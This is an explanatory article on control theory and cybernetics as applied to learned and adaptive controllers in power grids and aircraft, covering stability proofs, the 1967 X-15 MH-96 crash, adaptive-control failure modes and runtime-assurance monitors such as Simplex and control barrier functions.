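# Cybernetics and control theory applied to AI in critical infrastructure

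## Feedback, stability and learned controllers

Control theory studies how to keep a physical system near a desired state by measuring it and acting on the measurements. Cybernetics, which took shape in the 1940s, extends the same question to animals and organisations. Power stations, aircraft and chemical works have run on automatic control for decades, and many of them count as critical infrastructure. *SoK*, a review of artificial intelligence (AI) security by Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), defines critical infrastructure as systems, such as energy, water, transport and communications, whose disruption would significantly affect public safety, economic stability, national security or essential services. Engineers now also put AI components into such systems. These components learn their behaviour from data or from trial and error, whereas older controllers follow equations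 that somebody wrote down. The difference matters because most of the guarantees in control theory start from the equations.

### The feedback loop

A steam turbine in a power station illustrates the parts of a feedback loop. The generator on its shaft should turn at the speed that produces alternating current at 50 hertz, or 60 in North America. If a large factory shuts down, the steam delivers more power than the network takes out, and the shaft speeds up. A sensor measures the speed. A controller, here the governor, compares the measurement with the target and computes a correction. An actuator, here the steam valve, carries it out. Engineers call the system under control the plant, which here consists of the turbine, the generator and the network they feed. The sensor then measures the plant's new speed, which closes the loop. Feedback means using the measured result of past actions to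 choose the next one, and it is valuable because it can correct a disturbance without any information about the cause.

Feedback can also cause problems. Suppose the frequency is 0.08 Hz too high, and once a second the governor lowers it by *k* times the measured deviation, where *k* is the gain. If the measurement is fresh, a deviation *e* becomes *e* − *ke* a second later. If the measurement is a second old, the governor instead subtracts *k* times the previous second's deviation. The deviation then changes each second as follows.

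| Gain *k* | Fresh measurement | Measurement one second old |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8, 4, 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 8, 4, 0, −2, −2, −1 |
| 1 | 8, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 8, 0, −8, −8, 0, 8 |
| 1.5 | 8, −4, 2, −1, 0.5, −0.25 | 8, −4, −16, −10, 14, 29 |

With fresh measurements, a gain of 1 is ideal because it removes the whole error in one step. With measurements one second old, the same gain keeps correcting an error that has already gone, and the frequency swings between 8 and −8 forever. At a gain of 1.5 the swings grow, whereas without the delay they would grow only at gains above 2.

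### Stability and how to prove it

A state of a system is stable if the system stays as close to it as required, provided it starts close enough. Formally, for every distance ε there is a distance δ such that a system that starts within δ of the state stays within ε of it. If the system also returns to the state, the state is asymptotically stable. The endless swing at a gain of 1 is stable only in the weaker sense, because a smaller initial error gives a smaller swing. No grid operator would accept such a swing. Stability may also be local. A grid that recovers from the loss of one line may not recover from the loss of five. The set of starting states from which a system returns to a stable state is that state's region of attraction.

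Examples like those in the table cannot prove stability, because there are infinitely many starting points. In 1892 the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov published a method that avoids checking them one by one. For the loop with fresh measurements, the method can use the quantity *V* = *e*², which is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. Each step of the loop multiplies *e* by (1 − *k*), and therefore *V* by (1 − *k*)². For any gain between 0 and 2, (1 − *k*)² is less than 1, so *V* shrinks at every step from every starting point. With a gain of 0.5 and a starting error of 8, *V* falls from 64 to 16, 4 and then 1. A quantity with these properties is called a Lyapunov function. It behaves like the energy of a marble rolling around a bowl, which friction steadily reduces.

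The delayed loop needs a different function. At a gain of 0.5, *e*² goes 64, 16, 0, 4. It rises at the end even though the loop is stable, so it cannot be used to prove stability. The state of this loop consists of two numbers, the present deviation *e* and the previous one *d*. The function *V* = *e*² − *ed* + *kd*² takes account of both, and for gains above one quarter it is positive unless both are zero. Substituting the rule of the loop shows that each step multiplies *V* by exactly *k*. At a gain of 0.5 it halves each time: 32, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. At a gain of 1 it stays constant, and the loop swings endlessly. Finding a suitable function is usually the hard part, and failure to find one does not show whether a system is stable.

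Engineers want a stability margin, or some distance from the stability limit, as well as a proof that the loop is stable. The gain margin is the factor by which the gain can be multiplied before reaching that limit. With fresh measurements the limit is 2, so the loop with a gain of 0.5 has a gain margin of 4. A delay of one second lowers the limit to 1 and the margin to 2. Delays of two and three seconds lower the limit to about 0.62 and 0.45, so this loop stays stable with a delay of two seconds but not three. A common rule of thumb is a gain margin between 2 and 5.

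A margin also allows for what the engineer does not know about the system. If the valve acts *b* times as strongly as the engineer assumed, the loop behaves as though its gain were *bk*. With fresh measurements and a gain of 0.5, the proof holds for every *b* between 0 and 4, so the engineer needs only a trustworthy bound on *b*, not its exact value.

### Cybernetics and requisite variety

The American mathematician Norbert Wiener named the wider field in his book *Cybernetics* (1948). In the preface to the 1961 second edition, he treated it as an existing science and no longer merely a programme. The statistician Cosma Shalizi wrote in an online notebook entry, also called *Cybernetics* (1996), that the field seemed to have dissolved into others, which had taken over its few general ideas, such as feedback. In 2021 Shalizi added that it had been too optimistic to suppose people had absorbed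 those ideas wherever they were useful.

Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) presents the law of requisite variety, a theorem in which "variety" means the number of distinguishable possibilities. For example, a grid operator might face 12 possible faults and have 4 switching plans. In a table with a row for each fault and a column for each plan, each cell gives the resulting state of the network. The theorem assumes that no column contains the same outcome twice, so different faults lead to different end states under any one plan. Even if the operator knows which fault has occurred before choosing a plan, at least one plan must cover 3 or more of the 12 faults, and those faults end in different states. At least 3 outcomes therefore remain. The minimum falls to 2 with 6 plans, and it takes 12 plans to bring it to 1. Whether the operator can achieve the minimum depends on which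 outcomes the table contains.

Real plants often break the condition, and to their advantage. The heavy spinning mass of generators absorbs many small disturbances before anyone responds. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* includes such buffering as a term *K*:

*V*(*E*) ≥ *V*(*D*) − *V*(*R*) − *K*

Here *V*(*E*), *V*(*D*) and *V*(*R*) are the varieties of outcomes, disturbances and responses, expressed as logarithms. If up to 3 faults can lead to the same end state under each fixed plan, the operator's minimum number of outcomes drops from 3 to 1. All 3 outcomes may also be acceptable, in which case 4 plans were already enough.

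Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, objected that the requisite variety theorem is a limited tautology, not a general law, and that treating it as an empirical truth may lead designers to miss options. The first objection is fair but does little to weaken the theorem, because Ashby presented it as a fact about arrangements in a table, which doesn't depend on experiment. The warning about design is more serious. Once designers have counted the disturbances and checked the condition, they can use the theorem to rule out a regulator with too few responses, but it gives them no reason to expect that a regulator with more responses will use them well. A later companion, the good regulator theorem, links good regulation to having a model of the regulated system.

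### Controllers that predict and controllers that learn

Model predictive control uses the equations while the plant runs. At each step, a computer predicts the plant's behaviour over the coming minutes or hours and searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest penalty that respects limits on quantities such as temperature or voltage. It carries out only the first action, then measures the plant and starts again. Rollout is a related method that needs less computation. The computer simulates what would follow from each candidate action if a simple standing rule took over afterwards, and picks the best. In the governor example, the deviation is 8, the standing rule has a gain of 0.5, and the candidate corrections are 0, 4 and 8. If the penalty is the sum of the squared corrections and the squared deviations that remain after each of three steps, the candidates' penalties are 104, 42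 and 64, so the governor applies a correction of 4. Any error in the model carries over directly into these figures.

Reinforcement learning does not need equations describing the system. A program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and adjusts itself to favor actions that led to high total reward. The result is a learned controller that turns measurements into actions. It is usually a neural network, a function with many adjustable values. *Reinforcement Learning for Power-Flow Network Analysis* (2026) lists voltage regulation, frequency control, demand response and energy storage among its applications in power systems, and names safety limits, the amount of experience needed and rare but critical contingencies as the obstacles to deployment. Choosing the reward is also difficult, because training improves only what the reward measures. According to *Multi-Objective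 Deep Reinforcement Learning for Secure and Stable Power System Operation* (2026), the learned agents that grew out of a series of grid-operation competitions mainly try to keep lines from overheating and do not assess stability, even though an operating point within thermal limits can still be unstable.

If a neural network's output π(*e*) replaces the governor's correction *ke*, the Lyapunov function *e*² still shrinks at every step as long as *b*π(*e*) lies between 0 and 2*e*. A proof has to establish this for every possible deviation, though, and training covers only some of them. The classical proof also relied on a known rule for the next deviation, a bound on *b*, and a *b* that stayed constant while the loop ran. These are often all missing for a learned controller. Engineers may have chosen learning because nobody had a usable model, the simulator may contain a single value of *b*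 with no error bound, and *b* can change as a real plant ages. If training continues in service, the controller changes as well.

Some researchers build a stability condition into the training. *Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids* (2026) does this for small local grids, using a neural network that learns by copying another controller. Where no proof of stability is available, engineers can use other safeguards. With runtime assurance, a simple trusted monitor can override the learned controller before the plant leaves a safe region. Engineers can also use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to search a diagram of the controllers and their feedback for actions that could cause harm.

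Trial and error on a live grid would be reckless, so most training takes place in a simulator. The simulation gap is the difference between a controller's performance in the simulator and on the real plant. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026), a survey that covers the control of particle accelerators, attributes the gap to errors in the simulator's physics and to drift in the real machine, as temperature, radiation damage and mechanical settling change it while the simulator stays the same. Drift is a case of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions of training and those of use. A common remedy is to vary the simulator's parameters at random during training, so that the controller is trained on many values of *b*. This serves a similar purpose to a stability margin, but it only samples the range of possible plants, whereas a proof would cover the whole range.

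In *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), controllers failed on the physical hardware when the simulator used to train them left out a single damping parameter, a measure of how quickly motion dies away. The mismatched system also had the smallest estimated region of attraction.

*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) quantitatively compares a learned controller with a conventional rule-based one over 90 days in a calibrated simulator and 3 days on the real system.

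| | Simulator, rules | Simulator, learned | Real system, rules | Real system, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Security of supply (kelvin, lower is better) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency (per cent) | 69.7 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 72.4 |

The learned controller cut costs by 18 per cent in the simulator but raised them by almost 4 per cent on the real system. Three days is a short test, so the difference of 0.3 cents could be chance. The supply figure is harder to attribute to chance, since the rule-based controller scored 1.1 in both settings while the learned one went from 0.9 to 3.5. In both settings, the learned controller kept the heat storage permanently active, left one of the generating units idle, and did not exploit changes in the electricity price.

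### Where infrastructure uses AI now

Most of the AI used in electricity networks in 2025 and 2026 is outside the control loop of sensor, controller and actuator. *AI for the Grid*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an International Energy Agency survey in which 70 per cent of grid operators reported using AI for asset management and planning, and 54 per cent for grid development. Only 23 per cent used it in daily operations, with load forecasting given as the example. A forecast does not control the plant directly, but it can influence it through the people who rely on it. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* lists a New York audit of utilities' AI use that cited risk in a "growing dependency", and news that the utility Santee Cooper is moving to AI-driven forecasting with Google.

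Other systems advise operators and planners. California's grid operator is piloting an assistant that helps staff work through outage reports, according to *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), an Idaho National Laboratory study of electricity transmission and distribution. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and Amazon Web Services are due to use the laboratory's control centre to test tools for operators facing storms, wildfires or attacks, according to AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads*. Much of the advice concerns planning, where there is time to check it. Canary Media's *These AI tools could help get clean power onto the grid faster* reports that the grid company PJM and Duke Energy use AI in parts of the process for connecting new power plants. In POWER's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, a Brookhaven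 National Laboratory scientist says that studies for connecting data centres, which now take months or years, could take minutes. CSIS notes that operators are sceptical of relying on AI for critical decisions and prefer it in advisory roles.

Direct action is rarer. Stewart and colleagues write that utilities are still cautious about fully autonomous grid optimisation, and cite Entergy Louisiana as a successful closed loop. Its system uses smart-meter data to predict which transformers are close to failing, and has reportedly prevented 536 outages, partly by rerouting power automatically. However, replacing a transformer before it fails is maintenance, and the account does not separate outages avoided that way from those avoided by automatic switching. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* describes a clearer case, in which AI adjusts heating and cooling in commercial and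 industrial buildings by itself. In RAND's model of one very cold week in Europe, this more than doubled energy reserves and cut average costs by around 10 per cent, while automatic control of wind turbines saved almost nothing. RAND also warns of erratic decisions in emergencies that the training data represent poorly, which is an example of distribution shift.

### Four grades of evidence

Claims about learned controllers rest on evidence of very different strength. In live operation, the controller acts on working infrastructure as part of normal service. Entergy's system does this, although any count of prevented outages is an estimate of what would otherwise have happened. A field test also uses the real plant, but for a limited time and under special arrangements, as in the three-day test on the industrial energy system. In a simulation, the plant itself is a model. RAND's cold week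 was simulated, as were the 90 days in which the learned energy controller looked cheaper. Simulators can, however, stage emergencies that no one would risk on a real grid and that a short field test would probably miss. The remaining grade of evidence is argument, which includes both theorems and analogies. The law of requisite variety holds for any table that meets its condition, but applying it to a particular grid or cooling plant requires showing that the system meets that condition.

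## Self-adjusting flight controllers and the X-15 crash

Adaptive controllers adjust their own settings using measurements taken while the system runs. They were the earliest form of learning in safety-critical control loops, and engineers developed much of the technology for aircraft. US Air Force studies found the idea feasible in theory in 1956, and tests on F-94 and F-101 jets followed within two years. The lecture slides *Adaptive Control* (2018) describe the period as a "brave era" in which engineers had an idea, hacked a system together and flew it. The best-documented result is the Honeywell MH-96, which flew 65 times on the X-15 rocket plane and contributed to the crash that destroyed the aircraft and killed its pilot on the last of those flights.

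### How the MH-96 set its own gain

The X-15 was a research aircraft that a B-52 bomber carried to about 14 km and released. It could climb above 100 km, where there is almost no air for its tail surfaces to push against, and return a few minutes later through air dense enough to break it apart. The strength *b* of the actuator's effect in the governor loop therefore changed enormously within a single flight. A gain high enough for thin air would make the loop unstable in dense air. Controllers usually handle this with gain scheduling, measuring airspeed and altitude and looking up a suitable gain, but the MH-96 used no air data.

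A simple electronic model, with a time constant of half a second in pitch and a third of a second in roll, converted the pilot's stick movement into a desired rate of rotation. The controller subtracted the measured rate, multiplied the difference by a variable gain and used the result to move the tail surfaces. A higher gain made the aircraft follow the model more closely, but at a critical gain the loop began to oscillate. A device called the gain changer was designed to hold the gain at that point. It isolated oscillation near the natural frequency of the loop that drove the tail surfaces, compared its size with a fixed reference, and lowered the gain if the oscillation was too large or raised it if it was too small. In thin air the loop oscillated only at a high gain, so the gain changer raised the gain without any measurement of air density.

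The design deliberately left almost no stability margin. *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, an account by Thompson and Welsh from NASA's Flight Research Center, describes the intended gain margin as nearly zero decibels, a factor barely above 1, compared with the usual 2 to 5. The design also depended on reading one signal correctly. Turbulence, structural vibration, electrical noise and ordinary stick movements all contain some oscillation at the filtered frequency, which pushed the gain too low. Large, slow signals could drive the electronics to their limits, which removed the telltale oscillation from the signal and let the gain climb past the critical value.

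The system worked well for most of its service. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), it had only two persistent failures in 65 flights, and a pilot judged the aircraft "vastly superior" to the fixed-gain X-15s in ballistic flight and re-entry. Engineers had designed the system, the MH-96, without accurate aerodynamic data. It still gave acceptable handling when they altered the simulated aircraft until nobody could fly it unaided. There were warnings, though, on two flights when the tail surfaces reached their maximum speed and the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll. A fairly modest pitch command triggered one of these incidents.

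### The flight of 15 November 1967

Major Michael Adams's X-15 carried a new probe in a wing pod that day. The probe's commercial motor had caused no trouble at lower altitudes, but nobody had tested it for high altitudes. The timeline below follows *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, except where another account adds detail.

Adams dropped from the B-52 at 10:30:07. A minute later, at about 27 km, the probe's motor began to arc, sending electrical noise into the flight controls for nearly three minutes. Thompson and Welsh's record of the flight shows the noise repeatedly forcing the gains down and slowing their recovery. This would hardly have mattered near the ground, where the aircraft handled acceptably even at minimum gain. But at high altitude the aircraft needed the small rocket thrusters that steer it outside the atmosphere, and the MH-96 used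 its gain to determine when to arm them, because its designers had treated high gain as a sign of thin air. It armed the thrusters when the average gain rose to 90 per cent of maximum and disarmed them when it fell to 60 per cent. The noise held the gain down, so the thrusters stayed off for nearly all of the ballistic part of the flight, and Adams had no light or dial to show that they were off.

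Between 10:31:40 and 10:32:00 Adams rocked the wings for an experiment and overshot the planned angles, and the aircraft began to drift slowly to the right. It passed its peak of about 81 km about 15 degrees off heading. At 10:33:05 Adams switched to a separate stick that worked the thrusters directly. Barshi and colleagues think he then misread the main attitude instrument, which was in a rarely used mode, and so turned the aircraft further off course. The control room had no heading display, and at 10:33:25 the flight controller said that Adams was "a little bit high" but in "real good shape". Adams reported a spin at 10:34:01, when the aircraft was travelling sideways at about five times the speed of sound.

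During the spin, the large stick commands and fast rotation kept the gain changer from detecting the oscillation, and all the gains rose to their maximum. Adams, helped by the aircraft's natural stability, came out of the spin at about 36 km, upside down and diving. According to NASA's *Michael J. Adams*, the aircraft was still high enough for a good chance of recovery. But as the air thickened, the tail rapidly became more effective and the critical gain fell, while the actual gain stayed near its maximum. At 10:34:37 the tail surfaces began to swing back and forth through 20 degrees, as fast as their actuators could move them. This was a limit cycle, an oscillation that sustains itself at a fixed size because something in the loop has reached a limit. These surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, so Adams lost control of both. The swings also kept the gain changer from detecting that the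 gain was too high. At 10:34:54 the aircraft began to break up.

The accident board attributed the loss of heading to distraction, a misread instrument and possibly vertigo, and the break-up to the MH-96. Barshi and colleagues put more weight on the untested motor and on ground staff who had seen signs of malfunction but did not abort. They add that Adams could probably have prevented the limit cycle by disengaging the MH-96 when he switched sticks, as the procedure required. Thompson and Welsh concluded that the adaptive feature could not be "absolved", because in theory it was supposed to cope with such practical complications. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) described the crash as the only aerospace accident to have killed crew on a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

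### A proof for one gain

The MH-96 had no stability proof. During the 1970s theorists set out to supply proofs for adaptive controllers, and the simplest case shows both how they work and what they leave out. Let *x* be the deviation from the target, *u* the control action, and a prime the rate of change. The plant and controller are

*x*′ = *ax* + *u*,  *u* = −*kx*,  *k*′ = *gx*²

The engineer does not know *a*. If it is positive, the deviation grows when left alone. The gain *k* starts anywhere and rises as long as there is a deviation, at a pace set by the positive learning rate *g*. To prove that this works, pick any number *k*\* greater than *a* and define

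*V* = *x*²/2 + (*k* − *k*\*)²/(2*g*)

Differentiating and substituting the equations gives

*V*′ = (*a* − *k*)*x*² + (*k* − *k*\*)*x*² = −(*k*\* − *a*)*x*²

The right-hand side is never positive, so *V* never rises, and neither *x* nor *k* can grow without limit. Since *V* also cannot fall below zero, the total of *x*² over all future time is finite. The deviation *x* changes at a bounded rate, so it must then go to zero. The number *k*\* appears in the proof but not in the controller, so the engineer does not need to know *a*.

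The equations keep (*k* − *a*)² + *gx*² constant, which determines the path of the deviation *x* and the gain *k*. With *a* = 1, *g* = 1, a starting deviation of 1 and a starting gain of 0, the deviation peaks at 1.41 as *k* passes 1, then falls towards zero while *k* settles at 2.41.

If steady random noise keeps disturbing *x*, then *k* keeps rising, because *x*² is never negative and *x* never settles at zero. For noise of strength σ, the average of *x*² settles near σ²/(2(*k* − *a*)), and the excess *k* − *a* grows roughly as σ√(*gt*), more and more slowly but without limit. Engineers call this parameter drift. In the idealised equations it does no harm, since a higher gain only holds *x* closer to zero.

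Real actuators take time to respond. Suppose that the command passes through two stages, each with a lag of 0.1 seconds, that the designer left out of the model. For a fixed *k* and *a* = 1, the behaviour of the loop depends on the polynomial

0.01*s*³ + 0.19*s*² + 0.8*s* + (*k* − 1)

A cubic of this kind gives a stable loop when all its coefficients are positive and the product of the middle two exceeds the product of the outer two. Here that means *k* > 1 and 0.19 × 0.8 > 0.01(*k* − 1), so the loop is stable only for *k* between 1 and 16.2. Drift will eventually carry the gain past 16.2. Oscillations then grow, which increases *x*² and makes *k* rise faster. With *g* and σ both 1, *k* would take about four minutes to rise from 1 to 16.2 in the ideal loop. The lags enlarge the swings and shorten this to roughly half a minute.

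The gain *k* can exceed 16.2 even without noise. If the plant starts with a deviation of 16 and a gain of 0, *k* rises at 256 per second and passes that value in less than 0.07 seconds, before the actuator has had much effect. The proof is correct, but it assumes a plant without lags.

### Counterexamples and failures

*Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1983) showed that this was a general weakness of the algorithms that theorists had recently proved stable. It identified two "infinite-gain operators" in the error equations, which can turn a bounded input into an unbounded output. The rule *k*′ = *gx*² does this, because a small deviation that persists will raise the gain without limit. In the paper's best-known example, the designer models the plant as a single lag of one second, but the real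 plant has two further, much faster lags. With a fixed gain, the loop is stable up to a gain of about 17. The adaptive gain can be pushed past that limit by a sinusoidal command at the frequency where the fixed-gain loop is about to oscillate, or by a constant command combined with a small, persistent disturbance in the measured output.

The existing proofs had all depended on the designer knowing the plant's relative degree, which is roughly the number of times the plant smooths an input before the output responds. Two lags missing from the designer's model would raise it from 1 to 3, and few engineers could be sure that they had accounted for every lag in a real aircraft.

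A controller is robust if it still works when the system it controls differs somewhat from the model. A caption to Edwards Air Force Base's *X-15 in flight* quotes a NASA report that attributes the crash to a "stable, albeit non-robust adaptive controller". Calling the MH-96 stable may be generous, since nobody had proved that it was, but the description does distinguish stability from robustness, which the early theory had conflated.

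*Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution* (Anderson, 2005) treats the Rohrs example as one of several failures that engineers must understand before they can trust adaptive control. An older failure involved the MIT rule, which moves each setting in the direction that most reduces the squared error, much as neural-network training does today. The rule often works but fails unpredictably, for instance when the learning rate or the command is too large. Another failure was bursting. A loop can run quietly for a long time while its estimates drift, because quiet data contain little information about the plant. Eventually the estimates make the loop unstable, and the plant moves violently. That motion provides more information about the plant, so the estimates improve and the loop goes quiet again.

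Anderson also notes that a model identified from data is valid only for a restricted range of controllers. It may fit all the plant's behaviour under the old controller but mispredict its behaviour under a new one, so a change that looks like an improvement can destabilise the loop. Anderson and Gevers, in *Fundamental Problems in Adaptive Control*, add that when the plant is unknown, nobody can tell in advance whether the goal is achievable, and that signals may become extremely large before the controller converges. Their remedy is to limit how much the controller changes at each adjustment, which presumably also slows its response to a sudden fault.

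### Repairs and what they cost

A dead zone switches off learning whenever the deviation is small. Suppose the plant with two lags faces a constant push of 1 instead of noise. At a steady gain *k*, the deviation is 1/(*k* − 1). If learning stops below a deviation of 0.1, the gain settles at 11, which is within the stable range. With a threshold of 0.05, the gain would have to reach 21, and the loop becomes unstable before then. The designer therefore needs to know roughly how large the disturbances are. The controller also no longer adjusts its gain to remove errors smaller than the threshold, so these can persist indefinitely.

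Projection keeps the gain within a fixed interval. With a ceiling of 10, noise cannot push the gain in the example past 16.2. But the designer must know a safe ceiling beforehand, and the ceiling also limits what the controller can adapt to. If damage left the actuator with a twentieth of its strength, the plant would need a gain above 20, more than the ceiling allows.

Persistent excitation supplies the information whose absence causes bursting. A signal is persistently exciting if the integral of its square over every interval of some fixed length *T* exceeds a fixed positive amount. With several signals, every weighted combination of them must meet this condition, so that all the unknown parameters can be distinguished. The designer may have to shake the plant on purpose, which causes wear and reduces comfort and accuracy. Shaking does not help every learning rule, and under *k*′ = *gx*²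 it would only drive the gain up faster. In *Adaptive Control*, another set of lecture slides, Bernhardsson and Åström describe a more principled approach called dual control, in which each action is chosen both to control the plant and to learn about it. They call it conceptually very interesting but "unfortunately very complicated".

### Flying the X-15 again in simulation

Forty years after the crash, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, asked how a controller with these repairs would have performed. They simulated the X-15, reconstructed the MH-96, and modelled the electrical disturbance as an 80 per cent loss of effectiveness in one of the two tail surfaces, 80 seconds into the run. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off heading, departed from its path near the top of the climb and went into a spinning dive, while the adaptive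 gain oscillated in a limit cycle.

Their replacement builds on a conventional controller, whose gains they computed in advance for 10 points along the planned flight. An adaptive part adds corrections to make the aircraft behave like an undamaged one. The replacement differs from the MH-96 in how it handles the actuators' limits. When a control surface can move no further, the controller calculates how much of the error that limit causes and learns only from the remainder. A further term keeps the adaptive settings within a known bound, with a drawback similar to that of projection. With the same failure, the simulated aircraft finished the manoeuvre almost as well as an undamaged one, although its surfaces were at or near their limits for long periods.

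Dydek and colleagues concluded that with such a controller all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have ended safely. They based this on one simulated failure, in which a tail surface lost four-fifths of its effect, and one failure cannot support that conclusion. It also differed from the failure Thompson and Welsh described, in which noise pushed the gains down and disabled the thrusters, and minutes later a gain that was too high caused the aircraft to break up. Dydek and colleagues wrote that recorded data from the crash were not available, although Thompson and Welsh had published traces of the gains and surface positions decades earlier. Adams came out of the spin but the simulated aircraft did not, so the simulation never reached the dive in which the real MH-96 did the most damage.

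The stability proof is also conditional. The paper cites it from *Adaptive control of time-varying systems with gain-scheduling* (Jang, Annaswamy and Lavretsky), and the result holds when the commands vary "sufficiently slowly". The researchers returned to the accident in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010), which describes the work as an examination of "how and what if" scenarios. That is a fairer description of what the simulations can support, though they do give good reason to think that a controller should be designed around its actuators' limits.

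NASA drew on the same accident to design a more cautious controller for its Space Launch System rocket. Engineers kept a fixed-gain controller and added a simple adaptive part that raises its responsiveness when the rocket strays too far from its course and lowers it when unwanted oscillations appear. NASA (2015) says the design has direct ties to classical stability margins, which the MH-96 had given up. In 2013 an F/A-18 jet flew more than 100 rocket-like trajectories with this software. Engineers reviewing the accident also revived describing-function analysis, a pencil-and-paper method that predicts limit cycles by approximating each nonlinear part by its effect on a sine wave. Jeb Orr, one of these engineers, said designers who relied only on simulation might not have found the X-15's oscillation.

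### Neural networks on an F-15

In the 2000s NASA tested neural networks on a heavily modified F-15 in its Intelligent Flight Control System project. In the later version of the system, the network kept learning during flight. A conventional controller calculated the surface movements that should produce the desired motion, and the network added corrections when the aircraft responded differently from what the onboard model predicted. In one series of flights, engineers used software to hold one of the horizontal tail surfaces still, imitating a failure, and pilots flew in formation with another aircraft, with and without the network's corrections.

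In this field test on a real aircraft with an artificial failure, adaptation generally improved the response in pitch but brought a tendency towards pilot-induced oscillation in roll, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's responses fall out of step and reinforce each other. Following the model more closely does not solve this problem, because the pilot is also a controller, with a delay, and the network's learning rule did not account for how the pilot would react while the network was changing the aircraft's response.

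### Reinforcement learning and the old failures

While the plant runs, an adaptive controller usually adjusts a few settings within a structure that an engineer chose. Reinforcement learning can fit a far more complicated controller, but usually does most of its learning in a simulator. In 2023 Annaswamy and colleagues proposed combining them. In their method, a policy trained by reinforcement learning on the nominal plant supplies the intended behaviour, and an adaptive inner loop corrects for differences between that plant and the real one. They proved stability for certain classes of system, including some with limits on the size of the control action, and tested the method on a simulated quadrotor landing on a moving platform.

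This could narrow the simulation gap when the simulator's equations are right but some of their numbers are wrong, such as the value of *b*. It is less clear how much it can help when the equations leave something out, as with the two forgotten lags. The inner loop may then react to the resulting error by raising its gain, which is the worst possible response. Limits on how fast an actuator can move, which sustained the X-15's final oscillation, are also a different problem from limits on how far it can move.

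Learning controllers also still need excitation. Annaswamy and colleagues' method learns the true parameters only under persistent excitation, and a reinforcement learner has to explore for much the same reason. But operators want a power station or an aircraft in normal service to do nearly the same thing most of the time, and it does. A controller that keeps training on such data is open to the drift and bursting that Anderson described, now with thousands or millions of adjustable values instead of one gain. Freezing the controller after training prevents this, but the controller can then no longer adjust when the plant ages or breaks. Other researchers restrict learning to controllers that satisfy a Lyapunov condition, or keep a simple backup controller ready to take over. Both approaches still require some reliable knowledge of the plant, including how quickly its actuators can respond.

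## A trusted monitor around an untrusted controller in aircraft

*Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Sha, 2001) describes the Simplex architecture, which pairs a complex controller with a simpler, dependable one. Crenshaw (2008), in a thesis that Sha supervised, explains that this design keeps the safety of the simple controller while gaining the features of the complex one. The complex controller performs better but may contain undiscovered errors, whereas engineers have verified the simple one. A switching rule gives control to the simple controller before the complex one can bring the system to a state from which the simple one could not recover. Engineers need to verify only the simple controller and the switching rule, and their proof then holds for any complex controller, including a retrained neural network.

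Sha illustrated the idea with sorting. A fast, intricate program sorts a list, and a short test checks whether the result is in order. If it is not, a slow program known to be correct sorts the list again. A flight controller cannot redo a bad action this way, because the aircraft has already moved by the time the effect appears. The switching rule in a control loop therefore has to be based on an action's predicted effect.

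### The safe set and the barrier condition

A plant can be within its limits now and still be certain to break them. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall, moving at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but braking can no longer prevent a crash. A safe set excludes such states. It contains only permitted states, and once the plant is inside the set, a suitable controller can keep it there indefinitely. Engineers usually describe the set with a function *h* of the plant's state that is zero or positive inside the set and negative outside.

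For a car at distance *d* from a wall, moving at speed *v* and able to brake at a rate *b*, the stopping distance is *v*²/(2*b*), so

*h* = *d* − *v*²/(2*b*)

At 20 m/s with *b* = 5 m/s², the car needs 40 m to stop. If the wall is 60 m away, *h* is 20.

A Simplex monitor predicts where the requested action would take the car by the next control step, and brakes fully if *h* would be negative there. The car drives normally until the last moment and then brakes as hard as it can. A control barrier function allows a more gradual intervention. It is a function *h* for which some available action always satisfies the condition

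*h*′ ≥ −*αh*

where *h*′ is the rate of change of *h* and *α* is a positive number that the engineer chooses. The condition lets *h* fall quickly while it is large, and more and more slowly as it approaches zero. If the condition always holds, *h* never drops below its starting value times *e*^(−*αt*), so it never becomes negative. The monitor replaces the requested action with the closest one that satisfies the condition, and leaves it alone if it already does.

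If the car brakes at a rate *u*, then *d*′ = −*v* and *v*′ = −*u*, which gives *h*′ = −*v*(1 − *u*/*b*). The condition becomes

*u* ≥ *b*(1 − *αh*/*v*)

At 20 m/s, the monitor requires at least the following braking, in m/s².

| Distance to wall (m) | *h* (m) | *α* = 0.5 per second | *α* = 2 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | 20 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 50 | 10 | 3.75 | 0 |
| 45 | 5 | 4.4 | 2.5 |
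| 40 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

A small *α* makes the monitor intervene early and gently, and a large one makes it behave much like the Simplex switch. If the car starts inside the safe set, the condition never requires more braking than the brakes can deliver.

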